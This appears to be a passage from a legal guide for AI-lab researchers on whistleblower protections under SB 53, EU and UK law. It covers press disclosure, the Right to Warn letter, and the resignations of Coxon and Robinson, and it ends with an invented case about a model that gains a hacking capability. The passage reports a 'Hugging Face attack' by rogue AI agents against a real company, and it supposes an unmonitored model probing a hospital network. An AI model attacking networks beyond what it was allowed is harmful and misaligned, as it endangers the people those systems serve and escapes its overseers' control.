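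Reporting to a foreign authority is riskier. Suppose a researcher in London learns that her company is breaching SB 53. British whistleblowing law covers breaches of another country's law, so she can safely tell her manager or her own lawyer. If she writes to California's Attorney General, however, she probably can't rely on SB 53, because she doesn't work in California. The Attorney General isn't a British prescribed person either, so British law would protect her only if she met its strict conditions for wider disclosure. Those conditions also apply if she uses the AI Office's tool. Her job may entitle her to submit a report there, but the EU's protection against retaliation mainly covers people whose work falls under a member state's law.

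Her colleague in Dublin can report to the AI Office with full protection, since the Directive treats reports to EU bodies like reports to national authorities. Protection is again harder to establish for a report to the California Attorney General, because the Directive's rules for authorities don't extend to American ones. Either researcher can also report securities fraud to the SEC, which has paid rewards to people abroad. However, American courts have refused to apply Dodd-Frank's rules against retaliation to employees working overseas.

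The parent company may also try to sue in the United States. The American immunity doesn't mention foreign officials, so an American citizen in Dublin could lawfully send a trade secret to the AI Office under EU law and still face a claim in California. If she loses her shares, they may be hard to recover, because the American parent often grants them under a separate contract while the local subsidiary is her employer. An Irish or British tribunal can more easily order the subsidiary to pay compensation than make the parent return the shares. She therefore needs advice from lawyers in both countries before she sends anything.

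## Going to the press, to the public or out of the door

European and British law protect some disclosures to the press if the researcher meets certain conditions, but American law gives employees of private companies almost no comparable protection. A researcher in San Francisco who wants to warn the public therefore has to separate her own opinions from the information she promised to keep secret.

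### The legal cover for speaking publicly

SB 53 lists who may receive a protected report, and the list doesn't include the press or the public. California's general whistleblower law doesn't expressly cover them either. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal fraud law, doesn't protect reports to the media because it names federal agencies, Congress and supervisors as recipients, but not the media. Boeing had fired two auditors after they gave a Seattle newspaper information about problems with the company's internal controls.

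The federal trade-secret immunity covers only confidential disclosures to officials and attorneys, so it doesn't protect a researcher who goes to the press. The First Amendment doesn't protect her from a private employer either, because it restrains only the government. It also protects a news outlet better than its source. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court let a radio host broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public dispute because he had taken no part in the recording. A researcher who reveals a secret she promised to keep can't argue that she took no part in the breach.

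A researcher's confidentiality agreement normally continues after she resigns, and she has to protect a trade secret for as long as it remains one. The company can still sue her.

In California, if a company sues a researcher over her speech on a public issue, she can ask the judge to dismiss the case early. The company must then show that it has some chance of winning, and if it can't, it normally has to pay her legal fees. This works well against a lawsuit over her opinions, but it doesn't apply to a claim under the federal trade-secret statute. For a contract claim, a signed agreement and a published test score may be enough for the company to avoid dismissal.

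### What a researcher can say

A researcher can usually give her opinions, discuss what the company has published and warn about the technology in general. She usually can't reveal test scores, training methods or details of an unreleased model. The examples below assume that she has signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-disparagement agreement.

| What she says | Legal risk | How an outsider could check it |
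|---|---|---|
| "AI companies aren't careful enough." | Low | With difficulty, because the claim concerns no particular model or safeguard |
| "The company's published risk report never mentions attacks on hospitals." | Low | By reading the report |
| "Nobody monitors some of the company's training runs." | A contract claim, and perhaps a weak trade-secret claim | By inspecting the company's records |
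| "The new model broke into 14 of 20 test networks, and this is how we trained it." | A contract claim and a strong trade-secret claim | By examining the logs or repeating the test |

A researcher should be careful about confirming something that has already leaked. If a newspaper reports a rumour about an unreleased model and she says it's true, she has told readers something they didn't know, and the company can argue that she broke her promise.

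A non-disparagement agreement makes the first two statements risky as well, because it forbids even criticism that reveals no secret. Since 2022, a California employer can't use one to stop an employee from discussing conduct at work that she reasonably believes is unlawful. That doesn't help her if the conduct is dangerous but legal, so she should check any severance papers for such an agreement before she signs them.

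Truth is a defence to a defamation claim but not to a claim for breach of confidentiality. A statement that begins "I think" can still be defamatory if it implies a false fact, for example that the head of safety hid a test result. A researcher takes less risk by criticising a decision the company has announced than by guessing at an executive's motives.

### Speaking to a journalist anonymously

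Many states have shield laws, which let journalists refuse to name their sources. California's is one of the strongest, and Apple tested it after websites published details of an unreleased product in 2004. Apple sued the unknown leakers and tried to get their identities from the publishers and an email provider. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court blocked the requests, partly because Apple hadn't exhausted other ways of finding the leakers, such as questioning its own employees under oath.

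That reasoning protects the journalist but exposes the researcher's team. The company can still search its own computers and question the 12 people who saw the result, and the researcher can't lawfully lie under oath. If the company sues in federal court under the federal trade-secret statute, California's shield law doesn't directly govern that claim, and there is no federal shield statute. Federal judges often protect journalists' sources in civil cases, but they weigh the company's need for the name against the journalist's interest in keeping it secret.

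Reporters use terms such as "off the record" and "on background" in different ways, so before saying anything, a source should agree with the reporter on what may be published and how the article will describe her. A description such as "a person who ran the biology tests" might identify her to her manager. The reporter will also normally ask the company for comment, so the company may learn of the story days before it appears.

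A source may be able to sue if a journalist breaks a promise of confidentiality. Dan Cohen, who was working on a political campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters damaging records about a rival candidate after they promised not to name him as the source. Two newspapers printed his name anyway, and his employer fired him the same day. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't prevent him from suing the newspapers. He eventually recovered $200,000, though an AI researcher could lose far more than that in equity.

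### The Right to Warn letter

Eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and, as Sayidali and colleagues note, that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

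The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles, which have had different fates:

1. *Companies should not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by taking vested equity.* OpenAI and Anthropic have since removed non-disparagement terms from their standard exit agreements, though OpenAI had promised this shortly before the letter appeared.
2. *Staff should have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.* SB 53 now requires an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, and directors must receive its reports. It doesn't require companies to connect staff with an independent organisation.
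3. *Staff should be free to raise concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets.* Some employees now do this, but they depend on their employers' tolerance because no American statute clearly protects them.
4. *Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.* This has made the least progress. OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and SB 53 contains no such protection.

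The fourth principle is more cautious than it sounds, because the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. A company could still reasonably object that an employee might decide for herself that the process had failed. The EU's rules address this with deadlines and conditions that a court can apply, and an American law could do the same.

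### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. A reporter who had spoken to him said in an interview carried by TPT, a public television station, that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. On 8 September 2026, he resigned in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

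The posts contained no test result from an unreleased model and identified no missing safeguard. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't claim that either company's work was fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

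That admission weakens his posts as a report of misconduct, but it doesn't contradict them, because a person can think it irresponsible to join a dangerous race even if the company has followed every rule so far. The admission also makes him more credible, since he could have attracted more attention by hinting at a scandal.

Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic, which is good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right. He left after four months, and the company's shares start to vest after six, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He still held equity in OpenAI, so he hadn't given up every financial interest in the industry, but he had criticised that company too.

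Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

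Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, as paddo reports. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a day earlier, argued for slower AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. But he wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training, whereas Coxon had said that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was currently winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

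Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. By paddo's count, Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 got about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. paddo attributes the difference to the senior colleagues who agreed with Coxon. Their support probably helped, but the Hugging Face attack had also made the danger easier to imagine, and The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the posts appeared. View counts also overstate readership, since one person can see a post several times or scroll past it.

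### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

David Robinson had worked much closer to safety decisions. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he led the writing of its safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he warned that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He later told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken".

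Robinson wanted frontier developers to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have backup systems to stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He thought new rules and laws wouldn't be enough. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

The reply doesn't settle the disagreement, because a company's safeguards can improve every month and still fall behind its models. Robinson's job gave him a good view of how OpenAI prepared its launches, so his opinion deserves more weight than an outsider's. But outsiders would need examples to test it, such as a launch that went ahead after someone asked for more time. He might have had to reveal confidential information to give those examples.

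### General and specific warnings

A general warning is legally safer because it contains few specifics, but that also makes it harder to check. Coxon and Robinson mostly offered judgements about an industry, and a company would struggle to base a trade-secret claim on those. Forlini (2026) criticised Coxon for not telling the public what to do about the danger. That is a little unfair, since he had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, but a regulator who read all his posts still wouldn't know which model to inspect or which record to request.

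Support from colleagues helps less than it might appear to. Hubinger and the others confirmed that people at Anthropic really hold these fears, which is important because sceptics had dismissed such talk as marketing, but they didn't confirm that a particular model was dangerous. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal estimate, and people who read and discuss the same internal research may make the same mistakes.

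Suppose a researcher says publicly, "Nobody monitored the new model's tool-use training between 3 and 20 May." An investigator with access to the records could confirm or refute that in a day. If she is right, the company will find it hard to dismiss her. But she has revealed confidential information, including dates that perhaps only eight people knew. If she has misread a log, she has also damaged the company with a false claim that she can't fully take back.

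A researcher can get some of the benefits of both confidential and public disclosure by dividing the material. She gives the dates and the names of the records to the Attorney General in confidence, and limits her public statement to the company's published promises. For example, she might say that the company's last risk report didn't explain how it monitors training, and that the company should publish an independent check. She has to word this carefully, because even a pointed question can reveal a secret. She can also ask the company for written permission to publish a redacted result, although it will often refuse.

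### Leaving or staying

In 2024, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio endorsed the Right to Warn letter, which asked companies to let their staff speak out. On 8 October 2026, he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Bengio's advice is most convincing for people whose work makes models more powerful. A pretraining researcher who believes the race is reckless contributes to it every day, even if she objects in meetings. On Michael Davis's theory of complicity, that is a strong reason to stop. Leaving also ends her dependence on next year's shares, which can make it hard to judge an employer fairly. If enough scarce specialists leave together, the company may have to slow down while it replaces them.

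The argument for resigning is weaker for people who test models or build safeguards. Suppose ten members of a 20-person evaluation team are worried about a new model and resign. The company still has the model, and the ten who remain are the ones least likely to object to it. They may be right about this model, but the next alarming result will face less scrutiny.

Staying preserves access too. An evaluator who stays can see whether the company adds the safeguard she asked for, while a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date. The insiders who spoke to Axios in November could describe models that the public had never seen. An employee can also object before a decision is made and use the internal channel, and if she is a covered employee, SB 53 protects her when she reports to an authority. The act refers to employees, so its protection for someone who reports only after leaving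 is less certain. An employee who plans to report to the Attorney General and resign is in a stronger legal position if she reports first.

Resigning would also make it harder for her to sue, because an employee who leaves voluntarily usually can't claim wrongful dismissal unless the company made her working conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have left.

But access is valuable only if she can use it. Months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI executives had rejected two employees' warning about monitoring. A researcher who stays should be able to name a way she can still influence the company, such as a test she controls or a board member who will read her memo. If she can't name one after several attempts, "influence from inside" may have become an excuse for keeping a well-paid job. Hubinger's public reply to Coxon shows that an insider can sometimes speak openly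 without leaving, but a junior employee shouldn't assume her company would tolerate the same candour.

### What public warnings have changed

The clearest success is the removal of OpenAI's exit terms in 2024, which the company promised within a week of Kelsey Piper's first article. The change addressed the exact complaint. The disclosure revealed specific contract terms, which readers could check and which did not help anyone copy or attack a model.

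The Right to Warn letter probably influenced Congress, though this is harder to prove. Senator Grassley questioned OpenAI about its agreements in August 2024, and the whistleblower bill he introduced in May 2025 addresses the gap the signatories had complained about. But the SEC complaint and the press coverage of OpenAI's contracts also gave Congress reason to act, and the bill had not become law by early December 2026.

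Coxon's posts brought more attention to the danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how a specialist argument about the odds of extinction had suddenly reached lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. According to paddo, however, Sanders was already drafting it. Amodei's essay appeared four days after the posts and raised two of the same concerns, but the timing doesn't show whether he wrote it because of Coxon.

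OpenAI also slowed down that autumn. By 4 October it had cancelled its latest model over safety problems found in testing and had stopped training its most advanced models. Robinson's essay had appeared only a day earlier, so it can't explain decisions from the preceding weeks. Coxon's warning came early enough to have made those decisions easier, but the test results are a more direct explanation. California's lawsuit against OpenAI likewise grew out of the Hugging Face attack and the state's own investigation. A researcher who resigns publicly can reasonably hope to draw attention, but she has much less reason to expect the company to add the particular safeguard she wants.

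## A worked case: one capability jump under three sets of facts

This case is invented, including the company, the researcher and every date. An evaluation researcher works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer. Her team tests whether new models can break into a simulated company network. Each model gets one instruction, then works alone, and succeeds if it reaches a particular server.

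An early checkpoint (a saved copy) of an unreleased model succeeded in 12 of 100 attempts. On 9 November 2026 a later checkpoint succeeded in 71 of 100. Staff began using it in their ordinary work on 12 November. By 3 December the company had added no safeguards.

Her legal position depends on what else is true:

- Version A: the company's published safety framework sets no threshold for this skill.
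- Version B: the framework requires isolated machines and constant monitoring for any model that scores 50% or more on this test, released or not. The company has provided neither.
- Version C: the company has broken its framework as in version B, and on 20 November it also said publicly that none of its models had passed the threshold.

### Version A: no threshold

The company has probably broken no law, because SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds. The researcher's lawyer should still compare the framework with the statute. In AGORA's copy of the text, SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must describe, including how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use. Leaving one out is a violation that any employee may report.

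If the framework is complete, the researcher needs SB 53's protection for reports of danger, which applies only to covered employees. She very likely is one, because she tests models for hacking ability. The company must tell covered employees about their rights, through a notice in the workplace or in writing every year. If she has signed for a written notice, the company will find it harder to argue later that she wasn't covered. A product designer who saw the same result in a meeting probably isn't covered, and no California whistleblower statute would clearly protect him if he reported it.

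Her protection also depends on who would carry out the attack. The Institute for Law & AI reads SB 53 as excluding cyberattacks that a person directs, however large. Her concern can qualify if she fears that the model will attack a hospital network by itself while nobody is monitoring it, but probably not if she fears that a criminal will steal the model and use it to attack the hospital. The 71% score is consistent with both fears, so her report has to state that nobody intervened in the test after the first instruction and describe what the model can now reach from the company's systems.

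She also has to connect the danger to a single incident that would meet SB 53's threshold for deaths, injuries or property damage. A collapse in a victim's share price wouldn't count as damage, because SB 53 excludes lost equity value.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state didn't think the Hugging Face attack met SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. The company could argue that if hundreds of agents attacking a real company didn't meet it, a test on a simulated network can't be a catastrophe. But the incident rule mostly concerns harm that has already happened, while the protection for employees concerns harm that could happen. An attack that injured nobody in July doesn't prove that a stronger model would injure nobody in December. She would still need to describe a believable route from the company's systems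 to the hospital.

If she meets these conditions, SB 53 protects her when she tells her manager, who could isolate the model the same afternoon. It also protects a report to California's Attorney General, though he has no clear mandate to intervene. The SEC is presumably a "federal authority" under SB 53, so she could safely tell it about the danger, but it would have nothing to enforce. Neither the San Francisco police nor a newspaper is a federal authority.

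In Version A, she also has to reveal more secret detail than in the other versions, because she has to show that the model is dangerous. But the federal trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law, and she may not suspect one. She should therefore describe what the model could do and leave out how the company trained it and how its attacks work.

### Version B: a broken framework

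SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, so the researcher now has a violation to report. She no longer has to show that the model would attack without supervision or estimate how many people it could hurt. The company also can't excuse itself by saying that a simulated network is easier to attack than a real one, since it chose the test and the threshold.

Any employee, including the product designer, can report this violation under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. The law would protect the researcher even if she reported it to the San Francisco police, but they could do nothing useful with her report. The Attorney General's office can enforce SB 53, and it has been monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta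 Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

Section 1102.5, as reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a statute. If her manager asks her to give another 500 engineers access to the model before the safeguards are ready, she can refuse, and the company cannot legally punish her for it. She would not have this right in version A, because giving the engineers access would probably not break any law.

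### Version C: a false statement as well

The public statement is probably a second violation, because SB 53 forbids false statements about compliance with a framework. The company had the result on 9 November and made the statement on 20 November, so it can't claim that the statement was true at the time. It could still argue that it acted in good faith because the people who approved the statement hadn't seen the result, or that it was referring only to released models. The researcher can help an investigator by saying who received the result before 20 November, if she knows.

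If the court counted one violation for the missing safeguards and one for the statement, the fines could reach $2 million. The California Attorney General could also use the state's Unfair Competition Law, as he did when he made similar allegations against OpenAI.

Reporting to the SEC becomes useful if the statement could have misled investors, for example because the company was selling shares that month. The Dodd-Frank Act would protect her once she had reported to the SEC in writing, and she might receive a reward.

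The researcher may be most tempted to call a newspaper in version C because the public has heard something untrue. But she can't contradict the statement without revealing a confidential test result, and no American whistleblower statute clearly protects her if she reveals it.

The table assumes that she reasonably believes what she reports.

| Recipient | Version A: no threshold | Version B: broken framework | Version C: false statement as well | Secret detail needed |
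|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | SB 53 protects her if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic | Section 1102.5 protects any employee | Section 1102.5 protects any employee | Nothing the manager can't already see |
| Anonymous internal channel | SB 53 protects her if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic | Section 1102.5 very likely protects any employee | Section 1102.5 very likely protects any employee | The test's name and date |
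| California Attorney General | SB 53 protects her if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic | Section 1102.5 protects any employee | Section 1102.5 protects any employee | In A, how the harm could happen; in B and C, that the model passed 50%, plus the missing safeguards in B or the false statement in C |
| SEC | SB 53 probably protects her if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic, but the SEC can't act on it | Section 1102.5 protects her, but the SEC can't enforce SB 53 | Dodd-Frank also protects her if she suspects that the statement misled investors | The date of the result, and who knew |
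| San Francisco police | No clear protection | Section 1102.5 protects her, but the police can't enforce SB 53 | Section 1102.5 protects her, but the police can't enforce SB 53 | None worth sending |
| Newspaper | No clear protection | No clear protection | No clear protection | Even confirming the result may breach her contract |

### A three-sentence report

In version B, the researcher's lawyer could send the Attorney General this:

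> Section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code requires the company to comply with its published framework, which calls for isolated machines and constant monitoring once a model scores 50% on its network-attack test. An unreleased model passed that score on 9 November 2026, and staff have used it in ordinary work since 12 November. As of 3 December, I have found neither safeguard in place. The test result is in the evaluation team's run register under 9 November, and the infrastructure team has the records of who has used the model and on which machines.

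The report leaves out the 71% score because the framework's only test is whether the model passed 50%. The omission also gives the company less reason to invoke section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets. She writes "I have found" because the security team may be running a monitor she doesn't know about. An investigator can check by asking for the two sets of records.

She also accuses nobody by name in the report. Her lawyer can add a covering letter saying that she is making the disclosure in confidence and solely to report a suspected violation of law, as the federal trade-secret immunity requires. For version C, she would need to add a sentence quoting the company's statement and giving its date.

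### Changing one fact

*If she is an independent contractor*, she may have no whistleblower claim in any of the three versions. But the federal trade-secret immunity does cover contractors, so if the company has broken its framework, it may be unable to win a trade-secret suit over her confidential report. It may still be able to end her contract the next day. According to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page of the state's Office of Emergency Services, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident confidentially through an online portal. But a missing safeguard isn't such an incident by itself, and confidentiality wouldn't give her a claim if the company guessed who had written. She would do better to have her lawyer send the three sentences to the Attorney General without her name.

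*She works in Dublin.* Version A becomes much easier. Irish law protects a report to her employer about a danger to anyone's health or safety, so she needn't be a covered employee, and it doesn't matter whether a person would direct the attack. Version B becomes harder in one respect, because breaking the framework violates a California law that doesn't protect her. If she goes to the EU's AI Office, she'll want to identify a breach of the AI Act, such as a risk assessment that still assumes the 12% score. The company may reply that the Act doesn't cover an internal model.

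California's SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to answer an employee, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative cites the deadlines in the EU's Whistleblower Directive as a precedent for the state. Even under the EU deadlines, a researcher who wrote to the AI Office on 3 December might wait until March for feedback while her colleagues kept using the model.

*The company is listed on a stock exchange.* This makes little difference in versions A and B unless the company has told investors about its safeguards. She should check its annual report, because a sentence such as "we apply our framework to every model" could make the missing safeguards a securities matter. In version C, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could also protect her if she told her manager or a member of Congress that she suspected shareholder fraud.

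*Harm looks hours away.* Suppose that on the afternoon of 3 December the logs show the model probing a real hospital's network. She should first call whoever can cut the model off, probably the security engineer on duty. If nobody cuts it off at once, she can call the emergency number and the FBI. An intrusion may be a crime, so section 1102.5 could protect those calls even in version A. None of these laws lists the hospital as a recipient of reports, but if she can't get the authorities to warn it, she has a strong moral reason to call it herself. A company would also look terrible if it fired her for that.

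A letter to the Attorney General can wait until the next day, because his tools are subpoenas and lawsuits, which take time. Xinhua reports that after the Hugging Face attack in July, his office announced its investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

### Two mistakes

Suppose in version B the researcher sends a reporter the full evaluation file because she wants to be believed. The file contains the transcripts of 71 successful attacks, the tools the model used and the instructions that worked best. She doesn't need any of that to show that the company broke its framework, and some of it would help an attacker. She has also given the company a good trade-secret claim, a contract claim and an explanation for firing her that a court might accept. The company can now talk about the leak instead of the missing safeguards. If she sends the same file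 to the Attorney General a week later, the federal immunity may cover that disclosure but won't cover the earlier one.

She could also make the opposite mistake and wait until she is certain. Suppose she runs the test another 300 times, which takes until Christmas. She would learn very little from the extra runs. If the model's true success rate were only 50%, and the attempts were independent, the chance of 71 or more successes in 100 would be about 1 in 60,000. A faulty grading program is a more plausible explanation for the high score than luck, and it would distort the results just as badly over 400 attempts. She could check for that in a morning by reading ten transcripts to see whether the model actually reached the server.

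The law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken its framework, and she would have that after checking the transcripts and asking the security team about the safeguards. While she waits, the engineers keep using the model. The company might also raise its threshold from 50% to 80%, which SB 53 allows if it explains the change publicly. The first weeks of use would still have broken the old framework, but she would lose her best argument for making the company add the safeguards now.
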